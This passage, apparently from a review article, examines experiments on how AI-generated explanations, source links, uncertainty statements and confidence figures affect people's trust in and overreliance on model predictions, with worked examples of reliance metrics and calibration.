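ChatGPT had written one text for "winner" and another for "loser" for every song, so a plausible text was not a sign that the prediction was right. If 90% of right predictions and 90% of wrong ones come with a plausible text, finding a text plausible doesn't change the odds that the prediction is right. One participant noticed that the texts seemed plausible one by one but contradicted each other, which is a better clue. Spillner and colleagues did not include faithful explanations, so they can't say whether readers would have told them apart from ChatGPT's texts.

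### More trust, but no test of understanding

People may be easier to sway when a text explains a chart they can't read. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), 128 people saw seven charts of the kind engineers use to explain models, including SHAP and LIME charts and a heatmap over a photograph of a circuit board. Everyone saw each chart once alone and once with a text that GPT-5.6 Sol had written from the image and some background information. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5 (d = 0.47) and their trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01 (d = 0.39). The d values are the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual changes, so they aren't directly comparable with effect sizes from studies that compared separate groups.

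Participants agreed or disagreed with one statement about understanding and one about trust. The researchers didn't test whether participants could read the chart or spot a wrong prediction, so neither rating shows that anyone understood the charts better. The researchers compared GPT's texts with experts' explanations while developing the prompt, but the experiment didn't test whether a text's accuracy affected the ratings. A text with a rank, sign or value error might have raised both ratings just as much. The gains were largest among people who seldom used such tools, who are probably the least likely to notice a mistake, like the language learners who received flawed grammar explanations.

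Almost all of the rise in trust went with a rise in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have understood more and therefore trusted the model more, or that a logical-sounding text may have given them an illusion of understanding. The prompt suggests a third explanation, because GPT was prompted to end with how the chart helps real users and to include any relevant accuracy improvements. The circuit-board text therefore ended by reporting that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That is a good reason to trust the system a little more, but it doesn't help anyone read the heatmap.

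The sample text is about 200 words long, but people spent only about 5% longer on pages with a text, and the difference was not significant. Perhaps the text made the chart quicker to understand, or perhaps many people skimmed the text.

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, measured performance as well as opinions. They asked 213 people to adjust an imaginary egg cooker until it produced a perfect soft-boiled egg. A program recommended settings that were slightly off, and participants had five attempts per egg and got feedback after each attempt. For the first three eggs, they saw only the recommended settings. For the next three, they also saw an explanation of which settings to leave alone and which to adjust, presented as a bar chart, a list of rules or sentences written by GPT-4.

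The success rate rose from 29% to 54%. Some of that increase may be due to practice, since the eggs without explanations always came first. Practice can't explain the other main result, that the three formats did not differ significantly in success, perceived understanding or trust. With 71 people per format, a modest difference could have gone undetected.

The two studies are compatible. In the egg study, sentences replaced a chart and conveyed much the same information. Truss and colleagues placed text beside a chart, and the text added information such as what the colours meant and what the system was for. That extra information may have mattered more than the prose.

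### Scoring right and wrong outputs separately

Trust is useful if it leads people to follow right outputs, and it becomes overtrust if they follow wrong ones too. To tell the two apart, researchers have to include wrong outputs in the study and calculate two rates:

justified reliance = right outputs followed ÷ all right outputs
overreliance = wrong outputs followed ÷ all wrong outputs

Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI that is right about 50 of them.

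| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed | 35 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Wrong outputs followed | 25 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| All outputs followed | 60 | 70 |
| Questions answered correctly | 35 + 25 = 60 | 40 + 20 = 60 |

The explanation raised agreement with the model by 10 percentage points but did not improve accuracy, because people gained five correct answers by following more right outputs and lost five by following more wrong ones. A researcher who counted only agreement would report the 10-point rise as an increase in trust and miss that accuracy had not changed.

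Accuracy alone can mislead too. For yes-or-no questions,

accuracy = p × justified reliance + (1 − p) × (1 − overreliance)

where p is the share of the AI's outputs that are right. If p is 0.8 and both rates stay as they were in the example, accuracy rises from 66% to 72% with the explanation. Yet people are no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, since the gap between the two rates is still 20 points. They gain only because they follow a mostly reliable AI more often, and they would have reached 80% by copying it every time.

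Some researchers still report a single rate for how often people choose the model's answer. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from a model. One group saw counterfactual explanations that gave a range of values for each feature instead of a single value. When people later chose between their own estimate and the model's, this group chose the model's more often than people without explanations did, which the researchers call "demonstrated trust". That may well have been sensible, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But the rate doesn't show whether people chose the model's estimate when it was close to the true price and rejected it when it was far off. The group that saw ranges was also no better than the other groups at predicting what the model would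 estimate for new houses.

Another weakness of measuring agreement is that it includes people who would have given the same answer without the AI. Spillner and colleagues avoided this by asking people for their own answer first and counting only switches to the AI's answer.

### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) reported results separately for an AI's right and wrong answers. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered each question correctly. A fictional AI called Theta answered four correctly and four incorrectly, and its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The last column averages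 the results for right and wrong answers.

| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The explanations gave reasons to believe the answer but didn't describe how Theta had reached it. Many readers don't make this distinction. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine of them treated the reasons it gave as at least partly a description of how it had reached its answers.

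Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources brought back most of the overreliance, but it also raised agreement with right answers. On these figures, sources alone lead to more correct answers if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time, and sources with an explanation do better if it is right more often than that.

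Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but opened none. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that bad links might not help and might even make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

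A narrative written from SHAP values has no obvious equivalent of a source. Readers could check the narrative against the table of SHAP values, but the two can match perfectly even when the prediction is wrong.

Contradictions also made people more sceptical. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave "yes" as the answer to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of around 213 million for Brazil and around 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half. People still followed the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. Without any explanation the figure was about 73%, so a contradiction roughly cancelled the harm from the explanation.

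The researchers suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, but they didn't test this. They also didn't assign contradictions at random, and the questions with the three contradictory explanations may have been easier to get right. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so nobody knows how much less people would rely on a right answer if a contradiction in its explanation were highlighted. Detecting contradictions also can't catch errors that leave the text consistent, as changing a minus to a plus can.

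### Explaining doubt instead of defending the verdict

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations designed to reveal weaknesses that a contradiction would reveal only by accident. In the study, 208 people checked eight claims, each shown with an AI's verdict, a certainty score and two documents they could open on the same page. One group read an explanation defending the verdict. Another read an *uncertainty explanation*, which pointed to passages in the documents that made the AI more or less certain. The third group got no explanation. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

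| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty explanation | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

People who read about the AI's uncertainty used its verdicts least often, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. The groups did not differ significantly, and the gap between how often people used right and wrong verdicts was 37 to 39 points in all three. If the small differences are real, uncertainty explanations mostly made people more cautious about all verdicts. That caution does less harm here than it would elsewhere, because someone who doubted a right verdict only chose to do more research and didn't have to give a wrong answer.

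The texts were also hard to follow. One was about the claim that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating the energy invested in it. The AI judged this claim false with 31% certainty. That score was based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are. With only two options, though, 31% certainty in "false" sounds as if "true" were more likely. The explanation also listed one passage that increased the certainty and two that reduced it. Some participants called such texts contradictory and confusing.

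The certainty score affected people's decisions far more than the kind of explanation did. People used 62.6% of the verdicts with high scores and 46.5% of those with low scores, even though the researchers had chosen the claims so that high-scoring verdicts were no more likely to be right.

Almost everyone looked at the documents, probably because the documents were on the same page. But 83% of the group without explanations opened all of them, compared with 55–57% of people who had an explanation. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not lead to overreliance when people can check the evidence. That is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show that having them prevented overreliance.

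### Explanations only for people who distrust the AI

If explanations make people follow an AI more often, they should most help people who follow it too rarely. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026; first posted in 2025) tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing invented patients. Each person worked through 30 problems. On each one, they gave a first answer, saw a simulated AI's suggestion and its confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

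Doctors' trust in the AI at the start of a problem predicted whether they accepted its diagnosis. When the AI disagreed with them, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then added explanations by GPT-4o that supported the AI's suggestion, but only when trust was below 5. At those times, people rejected right suggestions 13–31% less often and their accuracy rose by 10–19%, compared with a group that never saw explanations. The combined rate of rejecting right suggestions and accepting wrong ones also fell, so the benefit outweighed any extra acceptance of wrong suggestions. Always showing explanations did not bring similar gains. It lowered the doctors' accuracy, and in one of the science experiments it made distrustful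 people reject right suggestions more often. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that these people had seen too many misleading explanations and stopped believing any of them.

When trust was above 8, people saw counter-explanations, written by GPT-4o, that gave one or two reasons the suggestion might be wrong. These cut overreliance by 10–23% and raised accuracy by 8–20%. The combined rate of mistakes again fell, so people weren't simply rejecting more suggestions, right or wrong. In the science task, making trusting people wait ten seconds before answering also reduced overreliance. Showing distrustful people the message "the AI is thinking" for ten seconds didn't help.

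This is the most promising remedy of the four, but the comparisons are less reliable than they look. Although the researchers assigned people to groups at random, whether someone had low trust at problem 20 depended partly on the explanations they had seen by then, so the low-trust moments in two groups may involve different kinds of people. Each group also had only 20 or 30 people.

The method would be hard to use outside the laboratory. It requires asking people about their trust after every decision, because the researchers couldn't infer it accurately enough from behaviour. Participants also learned the right answer within seconds, whereas a student warned in week 5 finds out at the end of the course, and a lender may wait years.

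### "90% confident" and "180 out of 200"

Developers can also tell people about the model's track record. *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models* (Zukerman and Maruf, 2024) compared two ways of doing so. Its 86 participants imagined living in a retirement village where an AI predicted who was at risk of heart disease. After reading an explanation of a prediction, some learned that the AI was "90% confident". Others also learned that its predictions had been correct for 180 of 200 residents like them. A third group saw both versions in turn.

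"90% confident" describes this prediction, and it is only as reliable as the method that produced the number. A model is *calibrated* if its 90%-confidence predictions are right 90% of the time, but many models aren't. In one of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments the AI was deliberately overconfident, and a reader couldn't have known that from any single score. "180 out of 200" describes past cases. Someone with access to the records can check it, but it applies to the present case only if that case resembles the earlier ones.

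Participants' willingness to accept a prediction depended mainly on how confident the AI was. They considered explanations better in several respects when they included either kind of figure, and preferred the version with frequencies. But the researchers had made up the figures (90% or 65%, and groups of 200 or 20), choosing ones that were easy to read, so the results show which wording people like and what persuades them, not whether it helps them reject wrong predictions. Spillner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which stating a model's accuracy increased trust even when the stated accuracy was only 50%.

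A true success rate can also mislead, most simply when the sample is small. "18 out of 20" and "180 out of 200" are both 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97% for the first and from 85% to 93% for the second. A model that is right 75% of the time will get at least 18 of 20 cases right about one time in 11. Zukerman and Maruf used both sample sizes, but "18 out of 20" always came with good news about the heart and "180 out of 200" with bad news, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of sample size.

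Past cases may also have been easier than new ones. Suppose a model got 157 of 160 clear cases right last month but only 23 of 40 borderline ones. "Correct in 180 of 200 cases" is accurate, but a person with a borderline case should expect the model to be right only about 58% of the time. If half of next month's cases are borderline, its overall success rate will fall to about 78%, even though the model hasn't changed.

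Restricting the record to people "like you" is meant to solve this, but someone has to choose which features count. One of Zukerman and Maruf's invented residents is a 76-year-old woman who smokes ten cigarettes a day. The 200 residents "like" her share her age group, blood pressure and triglyceride level, because those were the features in the explanation, but they don't necessarily smoke. Adding smoking would make the group more relevant but smaller, and the small-sample problem would return.

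The record also has to cover the right kind of prediction. If 50 people in a group of 1,000 will have a heart attack, a model might flag 80 people, including 30 of those 50, and clear the other 920. It would be right about those 30 and about 900 of the people it cleared, so its accuracy would be 93%. But only 30 of the 80 people it flagged would have a heart attack. Someone who receives a warning needs that figure, and "right in 93% of cases" would badly mislead them.
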